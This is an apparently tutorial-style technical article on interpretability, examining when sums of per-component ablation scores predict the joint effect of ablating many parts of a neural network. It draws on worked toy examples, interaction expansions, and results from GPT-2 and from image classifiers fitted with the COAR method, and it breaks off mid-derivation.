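# Linearity of component effects: when a sum of component scores predicts what ablation does to a deep network

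## Components, ablations and the additive model

An ablation overrides one part of a trained neural network, often by setting it to zero, so that a researcher can see how the output changes. The effects of ablations are linear, or additive, if each part has one fixed score and the effect of ablating any set of parts is the sum of their scores. There is no obvious reason to expect this in a deep network, which alternates weighted sums with non-linear steps, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer also works on the output of the layer before, so ablating fifty parts at once gives the remaining parts inputs that no single ablation would produce, and the joint effect need not equal the sum of the fifty scores.

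A sum of component scores does not generally predict the effect of an ablation, though it can come closer than one would guess. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) switched off random sets of 5% of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier, and sums of fitted scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs. They remark that it is unclear in advance why a sum should do so well. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, however, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating eleven attention heads together in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

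### Components and the output

A component is any part of a trained network that can be switched off separately. Researchers choose which parts to count. In a convolutional image classifier, a component is usually a filter, a small block of weights that slides over the image and produces one map of responses. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, it can be a single row of a weight matrix, an attention head (a unit that moves information from other positions in the text to the current one), an MLP (a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately) or a whole layer. Shah and colleagues count 64,512 components in GPT-2 by taking weight vectors, while counting attention heads in the small version of the model gives 144.

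The choice of components matters because a sum of scores that works for heads may fail for weight rows, or the reverse. A head contains many weight rows, so ablating it ablates all of them together, and its score already includes their joint effect. The sum holds by construction in a plain linear model with d weights, whose last step adds up d components, each a weight times an input.

The output has to be a single number. A classifier computes one logit per possible answer, a raw score that a later step turns into a probability. Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 6 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1 for horse, the margin is 1.5. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is right. It has a kink where the strongest wrong answer changes, for example from "dog"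 in the intact network to "horse" after an ablation, and this can make effects slightly non-additive even where every logit responds linearly. For running text, Shah and colleagues average the margin over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sequence. Studies of tasks with two candidate answers mostly use the difference between those two logits, which has no such kink.

A transformer's residual stream is a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the input, and every head and MLP takes the sum so far as its input and adds its output to it. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, writes a head's contribution as W·a(x), where a(x) is the head's activation on input x and W is its output matrix. Removing a direction from W deletes exactly one term from the sum. If the other terms stayed the same and the output were a linear function of the final sum,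 the effects of any set of ablations would add up exactly.

Ablating one component also changes the other terms. If a head in layer 5 is ablated, a head in layer 9 receives a stream without that head's contribution, so it computes something different. Normalization creates a second dependence, because many transformers divide the stream by its overall size before each block, so shrinking one term changes the weight of all the others.

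### Ways of switching a component off

Write a(z) for a component's activation on the input z. The common kinds of ablation differ in the value they put in its place.

- Zero ablation puts in 0. For a filter or a weight row, it sets the weights themselves to zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the average of the activation over some reference set of inputs.
- Scaled ablation puts in γ·a(z), with γ between 0 and 1. Shah and colleagues try γ = 0.5.
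- Resample ablation puts in a(z′), the activation on another input drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation also puts in a(z′), but with z′ chosen to match z in everything except the detail under study, for instance the same sentence with other names. This is the usual form of activation patching.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, puts in whichever constant does the least damage on average.

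Khemais shows that, for a single component, editing the weights and overriding the activation give the same values everywhere in the network, provided both apply the same projection and the edited network recomputes everything downstream.

Each of these operations replaces the component's output rather than removing the component. Later layers still receive an input from it, but the new value may never have occurred in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network and not inherently neutral. If a head's activation stays around 10 whatever the input, setting it to 0 puts the head in a very unusual state. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even a head irrelevant to the task can harm performance, because it can push later components that do matter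 outside their usual range.

Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about this particular input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may indicate a different input or contradict information elsewhere in the network. They measured both in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom handed the basket to" with the name that has appeared only once. For the median component, the extra loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. The optimal constant holds no information about the input either, so the excess loss under the other three methods is all spoofing. On this task, then,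 spoofing by the inserted zero causes nearly nine tenths of the extra loss that zero ablation measures for a typical component.

Mean and resample ablation stay closer to ordinary activations. They also delete less, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. They remove only the information that varies over the reference inputs and keep whatever is common to all of them, such as general English grammar. The two methods are not interchangeable, because mean ablation uses the average activation while resampling averages the effects, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) observes. Suppose a later unit squares an activation that is −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half. Mean ablation feeds the unit 0, so it outputs 0, which never happens in the intact network. Resampling feeds it −1 or +1, so it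 always outputs 1.

Patching from a matched input also differs from zero ablation in that it measures how a component's contribution changes between two inputs, while zero ablation measures the whole contribution on one input. Khemais shows that in general neither quantity bounds the other. For example, a head that contributes 5 logits to the output on both inputs has a patching effect of zero, but zeroing it lowers the output by 5 logits.

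Additivity therefore depends on the network and on the choice of components, output and kind of ablation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their aim as predicting the change in output that the shift in activations causes. Scores fitted with one kind of ablation can still predict the effects of another. In a small image classifier, the scores that Shah and colleagues fitted to halved activations also predicted the effects of setting components to zero.

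### The additive model

Number the components 1 to N, and let C′ be a set of them. The component counterfactual f(z, C′) is the output on input z after ablating every component in C′ and leaving the rest alone, so f(z, ∅) is the output of the intact network. With N components there are 2^N such sets, and for 22,720 filters nobody will ever measure more than a vanishing share of them. An additive model replaces that enormous table by N + 1 numbers:

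g(C′) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components i that are *not* in C′.

Here b is a constant and wᵢ is the score of component i. Shah and colleagues call the set of scores a component attribution. Ablating C′ removes its members' scores from the sum, so the predicted fall in the output is the sum of wᵢ over C′.

The additive model is linear only in the on/off switches. Its scores are specific to one input z, and a different image gets a different set. The network can therefore be arbitrarily non-linear in the pixels without contradicting the model.

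In everything that follows, a positive score means that keeping the component raises the output. The simplest source of scores is to ablate each component by itself and record the fall,

sᵢ = f(z, ∅) − f(z, {i}),

which is the single effect of component i, also known as its leave-one-out effect. Shah and colleagues write this quantity with the opposite sign, as the ablated output minus the intact one, which would give a helpful component a negative score. The scores from their own method, COAR, which fits the model to the outputs of many randomly ablated copies of the network, do follow the positive convention. A fitted score need not equal the single effect. Scores from single ablations are right by definition when only one component is missing, whereas fitted scores aim at sets of the size used for the fit and may be off for one component alone.

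### What a sum leaves out

Let Δ(C′) = f(z, ∅) − f(z, C′) be the joint effect of ablating C′. For two components, the interaction is whatever the single effects fail to account for:

Iᵢⱼ = Δ({i, j}) − sᵢ − sⱼ.

It is positive under redundancy, where either component can cover for the other and the full damage appears only when both are gone. It is negative under serial dependence, where one component works on what the other supplies, so that losing the second costs little once the first is missing. With three components there are three such pairs and one further remainder:

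Δ({1, 2, 3}) = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + I₁₂ + I₁₃ + I₂₃ + I₁₂₃.

The last term is defined as what is left after subtracting all the others, and the same recipe continues upwards. For any set T of components,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) Δ(A), summed over all subsets A of T,

and the joint effect Δ(C′) is then exactly the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of C′. This is Möbius inversion, a result that Gian-Carlo Rota published in general form in 1964. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) states the theorem for sums over any partially ordered set, and subsets ordered by inclusion are the case needed here. Gong and colleagues use it for ablated attention heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the corresponding expansion for activation patching.

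The expansion holds for every function of on/off switches, so we learn nothing about a network from it until we measure the terms. It does give an exact condition for additivity. Single effects predict every joint effect if and only if all interactions are zero. For one particular set C′, the interactions among its components only need to add up to zero, so a sum may succeed even in a network with many interactions.

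Even small interactions between components may have to largely cancel for an additive model to work, because there are so many of them. Fifty components have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If each component had a single effect of 0.1 and each pair had an interaction of only 0.01, always with the same sign, the single effects would total 5 and the pair interactions 12.25. With mixed signs, the pair interactions could sum to almost nothing.

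Interaction terms can also be large for whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts and replaced head activations with those from a prompt with different names. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which earlier work had identified as carrying out the task, lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Adding the two effects predicts a drop of 6.19 for all 144 heads, but patching them all lowered the difference by 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52 (figures are rounded). The 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, but they push towards the wrong name once it is patched, so patching them as well raises the difference by 1.08.

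The size of an interaction changes with the kind of ablation. For groups of GPT-2 heads, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports a three-way interaction term of 0.32 under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation, although the 95% intervals just overlap. The three pairwise interactions ranked in the same order under both.

### Scoring a prediction

To test an additive model on an input z, one draws new random sets of components C′, measures f(z, C′) for each and compares the results with g(C′). Three measures of agreement are in use, with different requirements.

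The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the measured and predicted values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ignores scale and offset. Measured margins of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 10, 20 and 30 have a correlation of 1, even though every prediction is ten times the measured value. Shah and colleagues average this correlation over inputs, and the constant b does not affect the result because it only shifts the predictions. Their test sets at a given ablation fraction (the share of components ablated at once) are all the same size, so the correlation reflects how well the scores predict differences in effect between sets of 1,136 filters. It does not measure whether the scores predict that larger ablations do more harm.

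R² is stricter and is usually defined as 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the measured values from their mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below zero. The predictions of 10, 20 and 30 score −566. If the predictions are first rescaled and shifted to minimize squared error, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation. On an input where the correlation is 0.65, the rescaled sum therefore explains 42% of the variance in the output. At 0.34, the average that Shah and colleagues found for leave-one-out scores in the same classifier, it explains about 12%.

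Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only agreement in order. Predictions of 1, 2 and 30 for margins of 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect rank correlation but a Pearson correlation of 0.88. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use rank correlation to compare two ways of ranking heads by importance, where only order matters. Rank correlation is also enough for choosing the least damaging of several candidate ablations, but not for predicting how much of the margin would remain.

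## Two small examples worked by hand

Take a network whose output depends on three components through

y = x₁ + 2·max(x₂, x₃),

where xᵢ is 1 while component i is intact and 0 after its ablation. The intact output is 3. Ablating component 1 lowers it by 1, whatever the state of the other two. Ablating component 2 alone changes nothing, because component 3 keeps the maximum at 1, and the same holds with the roles swapped. Ablating both lowers the output by 2. The single effects are 1, 0 and 0, and the interaction I₂₃ is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that components 2 and 3 do nothing, although together they supply two thirds of the output.

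Now let the output be y = 2·x₂·x₃, as when one component processes what the other supplies. The intact output is 2, and ablating either component or both reduces it to 0. Each single effect is 2 and the joint effect is also 2, so I₂₃ = 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Adding the single effects predicts a drop of 4, twice the entire output.

The joint effect of the pair is the same in both functions, but the single effects are 0 in one and 2 in the other. Therefore, no formula can compute joint effects from single effects without further measurements.

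### Fitting a sum to random ablations

Suppose a researcher ablates each component with probability α, independently of the others, and fits a constant and three scores to the first function by least squares. At α = 0.5 all eight combinations of switches are equally likely, and the best sum is

g = 0.5 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

It misses the true output by exactly 0.5 in every one of the eight cases. The output has a variance of 1 and the squared error is 0.25, so R² is 0.75. Other ablation fractions give different scores:

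| α | Score of 1 | Score of 2 and of 3 | Constant | R² | Predicted joint effect of 2 and 3 (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.805 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.960 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

As α falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the fit improves but the prediction for ablating components 2 and 3 together gets worse. At α = 0.05, both are missing in only one draw out of 400, and most of the variation in the output comes from component 1, which the sum captures exactly. Without the x₁ term, R² at α = 0.05 would be under 0.10. The draws with components 2 and 3 both missing account for 90% of the squared error, and in each the predicted output is 1.805 too high.

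For the serial pair, y = 2·x₂·x₃, the fitted scores are 1 each at α = 0.5 and 1.9 each at α = 0.05. R² at α = 0.05 is 0.97, yet the predicted joint effect is 3.8 instead of 2. At α = 0.5 the redundant and serial pairs have identical scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish them, though their constants differ (0.5 and −0.5 respectively).

### Fitted scores as average effects

The scores in the table follow a general rule. Under independent ablation the switches are uncorrelated, so each least-squares coefficient is the covariance of the output with that switch divided by the variance of the switch. For a switch with two positions this ratio equals the mean output with component i intact minus the mean output with it ablated:

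wᵢ = E[f with i intact − f with i ablated],

where the average runs over random states of all the other components. In the redundant pair, component 2 makes a difference of 2 if component 3 is missing, which has probability α, and none otherwise. Its score is therefore 2α. In the serial pair it matters only if the other component is intact, so the score is 2(1 − α).

The rule comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the switches correspond to players who join a coalition or stay out. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves it for players who join independently, each with their own probability. Hammer and Holzman had earlier shown that for α = 0.5 the best-fitting scores are the players' Banzhaf power indexes. A player's Banzhaf index is the average difference the player makes by joining, taken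 over all coalitions of the other players. Averaging the scores over every α from 0 to 1 gives a different index, the Shapley value.

A similar result holds for linear datamodels, which predict how a network would do on a test input from the examples in its training set, with one score per example. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that each fitted score is the average effect of including that example, over random choices of the rest. It also shows that, in the notation used here, a lasso penalty of strength λ moves every score towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)) and sets any score smaller than that to exactly zero. At α = 0.05, a penalty of only 0.0095 would set the scores of the redundant pair to zero.

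Writing the average effect in terms of the interactions defined earlier shows how it depends on α:

wᵢ = sᵢ + α·Σ Iᵢⱼ + α²·Σ Iᵢⱼₖ + …,

where the sums run over all pairs containing i, all triples containing i, and so on. As α goes to 0, the score tends to the single effect sᵢ. How small α has to be depends on the number of components, because each component belongs to N − 1 pairs. In the image classifier with 22,720 filters, a score fitted at α = 0.05 averages over states in which about 1,136 other filters are missing, so it may be far from the single effect.

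Interactions can also depend on α. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players, where the output is 1 if at least two take part. If the players are components and the third is intact, the other two are redundant, because the output survives losing either one but not both. If the third is missing, both of the others are necessary and the pair is serial. The interaction is +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and its average is 1 − 2α, which is zero at α = 0.5. A researcher who measured only average pair interactions at α = 0.5 would find none, although the output is not a sum.

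### How the variance divides

R² has an exact formula under independent ablation. Write v = α(1 − α), which is the variance of one switch, and let cᵢⱼ be the interaction of components i and j averaged over random states of the others. Then

Var(f) = v·Σ wᵢ² + v²·Σ cᵢⱼ² + v³·Σ cᵢⱼₖ² + …

The first term is the part that the best sum explains, and the remaining terms are the residual. This is the Fourier expansion of a function of on/off switches, which writes f as a weighted sum of products of centred switches. These products are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Saunshi and colleagues express the error of the best linear datamodel as the total squared weight of all terms of order two and higher. For the redundant example at α = 0.05, the main effects contribute 0.0484 to the variance and the single pair contributes 0.0090, which gives the R² of 0.84.

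Each pair term has a factor of v², which is much smaller than v when α is small, but there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and only N main effects. If all scores had the same size w and all pair interactions the same size c, the pairs would contribute v(N − 1)/2·(c/w)² times as much variance as the main effects. For 22,720 components and α = 0.05, v(N − 1)/2 is about 540. Even without interactions among three or more components, the main effects would explain at least half of the variance only if a typical pair interaction were no more than about 1/23 the size of a typical score.

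Saunshi and colleagues use the same expansion to test for additivity without fitting scores. They draw a random set, redraw each switch with probability 1 − ρ, and measure the covariance of the two outputs. A term of order k contributes ρᵏ times its variance, so an additive output with variance 1 would have a covariance of 0.5 at ρ = 0.5. The redundant example at α = 0.5 has a covariance of 0.75·0.5 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.4375, which is lower because of the interaction. The number of measurements needed for a given accuracy does not grow with N, whereas an ordinary regression may need a number proportional to N.

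When they applied the test to 1,000 test images, with training examples as the switches, almost half had a residual below 0.1. This overstates the fit, because they divide the residual by the mean square of the output and not by its variance. A large average margin therefore makes the ratio small even where the sum explains little. On their measure, the redundant example at α = 0.5 has a residual of 0.25/5 = 0.05, although the sum leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Dividing by the mean square probably also explains part of why they found the worst fit for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

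### Random sets and chosen sets

A good average fit only weakly limits the error for one chosen set. A particular group of k components is removed together with probability αᵏ, so an average error of E on such draws adds only αᵏE² to the mean squared error. E can therefore be as large as the root-mean-square error divided by α^(k/2). For the redundant pair at α = 0.05, the root-mean-square error is 0.095 and the limit is 20 times that, or 1.9, which is close to the actual error of 1.805. For a group of five components at the same α, the factor would be about 1,800 instead of 20. Saunshi and colleagues derive a bound of this form for deleted groups of training examples.

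They also show that the exponential growth can occur, using an output that is 1 when more than half of a group is present and 0 otherwise. Nine components are enough to see it. At α = 0.1, a component's score is 0.0046, the probability that exactly four of the other eight are intact, because only then does the component matter. Ablating five of the nine lowers the output from 1 to 0, while the sum of their scores predicts a fall of 0.023.

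Whether effects add can depend on which output is measured. If the probability of the correct answer is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the number of supporting examples, it saturates near 1, where deleting one example barely changes it. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the sigmoid and leaves a sum, so the effects of deletions add exactly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest this is partly why datamodels fitted to a margin work well, and the same argument applies to the correct-class margin in ablation studies. But the argument covers only a non-linearity at the very end of the computation. In the redundant pair, three of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃ give the same output, and they still do after any rescaling. The single effects remain 0 and the joint effect remains nonzero, so no choice of scale makes that pair additive.

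### An attention head followed by an MLP

The two toy functions have a counterpart inside every block of a standard transformer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses an attention head together with the MLP of the same block. Let r be the residual stream just after attention, including the head's output η. The MLP reads N(r) and adds M(N(r)) to the stream, where N from here on stands for normalization, which divides the stream by its root mean square. Let Q pick out the part of the MLP's output that the ablation deletes, with Q = I for the whole output. The stream after the block is then

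- r + M(N(r)) with everything intact,
- r − η + M(N(r − η)) without the head,
- r + M(N(r)) − Q·M(N(r)) without the chosen part of the MLP's output,
- r − η + M(N(r − η)) − Q·M(N(r − η)) without either.

Subtracting each of the last three from the intact stream gives the two single effects and the joint effect. The joint effect minus the single effects is

Q[M(N(r − η)) − M(N(r))],

which is the change that the head's ablation causes in the deleted part of the MLP's output. If the answer depends linearly on the stream at this point, applying that linear map gives the interaction in logits.

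The interaction is zero if the head adds nothing on this input, or if deleting the head's output does not change the MLP's output. The second case occurs, for example, when the relevant MLP neurons are ReLUs that stay off with or without the head. It also occurs when η points along r and removing it only shortens the stream, because normalization restores the length. Even if the MLP is linear, with no normalization and a plain matrix for M, the interaction is −QMη, which is generally not zero. The effects of ablating two layers in sequence multiply, as in y = 2·x₂·x₃, even in a fully linear network.

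Replacing the MLP's output with its average instead of zero changes the MLP's single effect but not the interaction, since any constant cancels in the subtraction. Replacing the head's output with its average does change the interaction, because η becomes the difference between the head's output and that average.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with r = (7, 1) and η = (6, 0), so r − η = (1, 1). The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so N(r) = (1.4, 0.2). The root mean square of (1, 1) is 1, so N(r − η) = (1, 1). The output is the sum of the two coordinates after the block. The MLP is a single ReLU neuron that reads one normalized coordinate and adds twice its activation to the second coordinate of the stream.

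| The neuron reads | Intact output | Head's single effect | MLP's single effect | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 10.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 8.8 | −0.8 |
| Second coordinate | 8.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 6.4 | +1.6 |

The neuron that reads the first coordinate works on what the head wrote there, so the pair shows serial dependence. The other neuron reads a coordinate to which the head adds nothing. Removing the head still raises this neuron's output from 0.4 to 2, because without the head's large contribution, normalization divides by a smaller number. The pair therefore looks redundant, even though the neuron, unlike real backup heads in GPT-2, does nothing similar to the head's job. An MLP with both neurons would have an interaction of +0.8, because the negative term would cancel half of the positive one.

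Khemais expands the change in the MLP's output into a part proportional to η plus a remainder whose size is at most a constant times the square of η's length. When η is small, the proportional part dominates, so halving the head's output roughly halves the interaction. In the numerical case, η makes up most of the stream, and the proportional part badly underestimates the interaction for the neuron that reads the second coordinate, giving +0.34 when the true value is +1.6.

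Khemais's theorem concerns (I − Q)[M(N(r − η)) − M(N(r))], the change in the part of the MLP's output that survives the ablation, which differs slightly from the interaction above. It is the error of a sum that scores the head by its direct contribution η, with the MLP frozen at its intact value. Khemais proves that this error is zero if the ablation affects only the MLP, but generally not if it affects the head. If the head is scored by its single effect instead, the sum is exact when only the head is ablated and usually wrong when the MLP is ablated too. When the ablation deletes the whole MLP output, the sum is exact with direct contributions but not with single effects.

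### What the theorems cover and what the tests found

The same paper proves a result about decisions rather than outputs. Suppose a network decides by the sign of its output, and three components each contribute −0.5 on one input and +1 on another. On the first input the rest of the network contributes 0.5, so the output is −1. Patching any one component from the other input adds 1.5 and flips the decision, while ablating one adds only 0.5 and does not. Khemais presents this as the typical pattern of redundancy, but the output is additive. Ablating all three components adds 1.5, the sum of their separate effects, and flips the decision. Counting flipped decisions can therefore make components look redundant even when they don't interact.

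Khemais tested the theory on five four-layer transformers trained to look up values in a short list of pairs, where a marker indicates which of two formats the query uses. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers less often when the measured interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. On a second task and a smaller network, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 combinations. These correlations are less impressive because both quantities measure the additive model's accuracy. The interaction is the largest error in its predicted output, and the other quantity is the share of inputs on which its predicted answer was right. A threshold that had separated good from bad predictions on the first 14 combinations failed on the rest, and Khemais withdrew it.

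In one of these networks, ablating a single head produced one particular wrong answer on 93% of inputs in the first format. Also ablating the MLP in the same layer restored accuracy on that format to 99.7%, but caused a systematic error on 97.7% of inputs in the second format. These results alone do not demonstrate an interaction, because a head and an MLP with scores of opposite sign could produce the same reversal, and Khemais's measurements show contributions that do not balance across the two formats within the additive model.

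When the ablated components are in different layers, the error of the frozen sum splits exactly into one term for each affected layer and a cross-layer remainder, which Khemais derives in the companion paper on cross-layer interaction. For two layers, the remainder is the negative of the interaction between the two groups of ablated components. In the 18 multi-layer combinations from the small transformers, the median size was 0.31 logits for the sum of the single-layer terms, 0.59 for the remainder and 0.30 for the total. The two parts often largely cancelled, and the total could not be predicted from the single-layer terms.

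Khemais has no usable bound on the remainder. The companion paper bounds how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one earlier position, and the bound held at all 12 places checked in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with 28 layers. But it was 12 to 111 times larger than the measured response, and a version computed from the weights alone was too large by four to six orders of magnitude. Multiplying such factors over many layers would probably give a number too large to be useful. The paper also gives a bound on curvature, which is the constant in the second-order remainder.

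The test on the pretrained model used five pairs of IOI sentences. For each pair, Khemais searched all 364 heads and MLPs by activation patching and selected six components. Three of the five selections contained both a head and an MLP. For these, Khemais compared the joint effect of zeroing one head and one MLP with the sum of their individual effects. The discrepancies were 12.4%, 32.7% and 6.6% of the sum of the individual effects' absolute values. In the third case, the joint effect fell short of the sum of the individual effects by 0.117 logits.

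The theorem covers a head and the MLP of its own block, and none of the three pairs fits that description. In two of them the MLP is in layer 22 or 23 and the head is in layer 25, so ablating the head cannot change the MLP's input. In the third, the head is three layers before the MLP. Khemais calls the outcome mixed. Interactions between distant components in a real model can be a third as large as the effects themselves, but the theorem's formula has so far been checked only on small networks trained for the purpose.

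## Image classifiers: a sum fitted to random ablations

Khemais ablated a few parts at a time. Shah and colleagues ran the first large test of an additive model, on image classifiers with up to 82,944 components. Their method, COAR, estimates the component scores by regression.

### How COAR works

For one image z and N components, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random set of exactly αN components.
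2. Set their weights to zero, run the ablated network on z and record the correct-class margin.
3. Repeat this m times, then fit a constant and N scores by least squares. The inputs to the regression are ablation vectors, which have a 1 for every intact component and a 0 for every ablated one.
4. Draw new sets that played no part in the fit, and correlate their measured margins with the predicted ones.

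The method needs only forward passes, but it needs many because every image gets its own regression. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so running them all through 50,000 ablated copies of the network takes 500 million forward passes.

Because all the ablated sets have the same size, the number of intact components is always (1 − α)N, and the data determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level. For example, in a network with 22,720 filters and α = 5%, adding 0.001 to every score and subtracting 21.584 from the constant leaves every prediction for sets of 1,136 filters unchanged. The fit therefore gives no information on how much more harm ablating 10% of the filters does than ablating 5%. Measuring that would require sets of different sizes.

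### The networks and their parts

| Network | Images | Components | Accuracy when intact | α | Ablated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 2,300 filters | 91% | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 75.4% | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 80.7% | 5% | 200,000 |

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet is a convolutional network whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as transformer blocks do. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them like words. For the ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues report 2,306 filters in the main text and 2,344 in the appendix, a difference too small to matter here.

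A zeroed filter in a ResNet still affects later layers because batch normalization follows each convolution. Batch normalization subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If the stored mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a zeroed filter gives a constant −1.5 at every position before the scale and shift.

In the vision transformer, each of the 12 blocks has 6,912 weight rows. Of these, 2,304 compute the attention queries, keys and values, 768 produce the attention output, 3,072 are the hidden neurons of the MLP and 768 produce its output. Some of these rows interact by construction. How strongly one patch attends to another depends on a sum of products, each multiplying the output of a query row by that of the matching key row. Ignoring biases, zeroing either row removes the product, and zeroing both removes nothing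 more, as in y = 2·x₂·x₃. At α = 5%, however, few runs zero both rows in a pair.

### How well the sums predict

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other ways to score components. Leave-one-out uses the single effects as scores. Gradient-times-parameters estimates the single effects without running any ablations, by multiplying the gradient of the margin with respect to a component's weights by the change that ablation would make to those weights. Neuron conductance and internal influence, two older measures of importance, build on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

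| Network | α in the test | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-parameters | Neuron conductance | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% (as fitted) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% (as fitted) | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
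| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% (as fitted) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These are average correlations from the study's main figure. In the text, Shah and colleagues give 0.74 and 0.70 for the ResNet-18 at 10% and 12.5%.

COAR does best in every row. The vision transformer has by far the most components, but its margin is the easiest to predict. A correlation of 0.76 on an image means the rescaled sum explains 58% of the variance in that image's margin.

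Shah and colleagues describe the decline in correlation at larger α as graceful. They illustrate it with the ResNet-18, where they raised α by only half and the decline was mild. Doubling α in the ResNet-50 lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48, and the explained variance from about 42% to 23%.

Neuron conductance and internal influence both vary the input and leave the weights intact, so there is no strong reason to expect them to predict the effect of removing a thousand filters. Their near-zero figures here are therefore weak evidence about whether they suit their original purpose.

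The study also shows scatter plots for ten randomly picked images. COAR's correlation ranges from 0.78 to 0.82 on the five from CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.77 on the five from ImageNet. All ten correlations are above the average for their network. A minority of badly predicted images could be pulling the averages down, or the ten images may not be representative. COAR also beats leave-one-out on all ten, with the smallest gap on a CIFAR-10 image (0.78 against 0.71) and the largest on an ImageNet image (0.66 against 0.28).

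Other networks gave similar correlations. A vision transformer for CIFAR-10, with 31,728 neurons as components, reached 0.65. CLIP ViT-B/16, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, reached about 0.7 with 3% of its weight rows ablated. Correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 on the CIFAR-10 training images and on corrupted test images, such as those with added blur, noise or snow. Shah and colleagues fitted new scores to every corrupted image, so the result shows that a sum can also describe the network's behaviour on unusual images. It doesn't show that the scores from a clean image would work for a blurred one.

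The fitted scores also seem to track what is in the image. For some randomly chosen filters of the ResNet-50, the images with the highest scores share a subject, such as purple flowers or watch faces. For others, the images look unrelated.

### Why fitted scores beat single effects

The single effects' correlation of 0.34 in the ResNet-50 shows that components interact, since the correlation would be 1 in an additive network. But this doesn't explain how a different set of N numbers can predict so much better with the same additive formula.

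The output at a given α can be written as a constant, plus the best sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with every switch. Now predict it with some other scores ŵᵢ. Under independent ablation, the covariance between prediction and output is α(1 − α)·Σ ŵᵢwᵢ, because the remainder drops out. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = cos(ŵ, w) · √R²,

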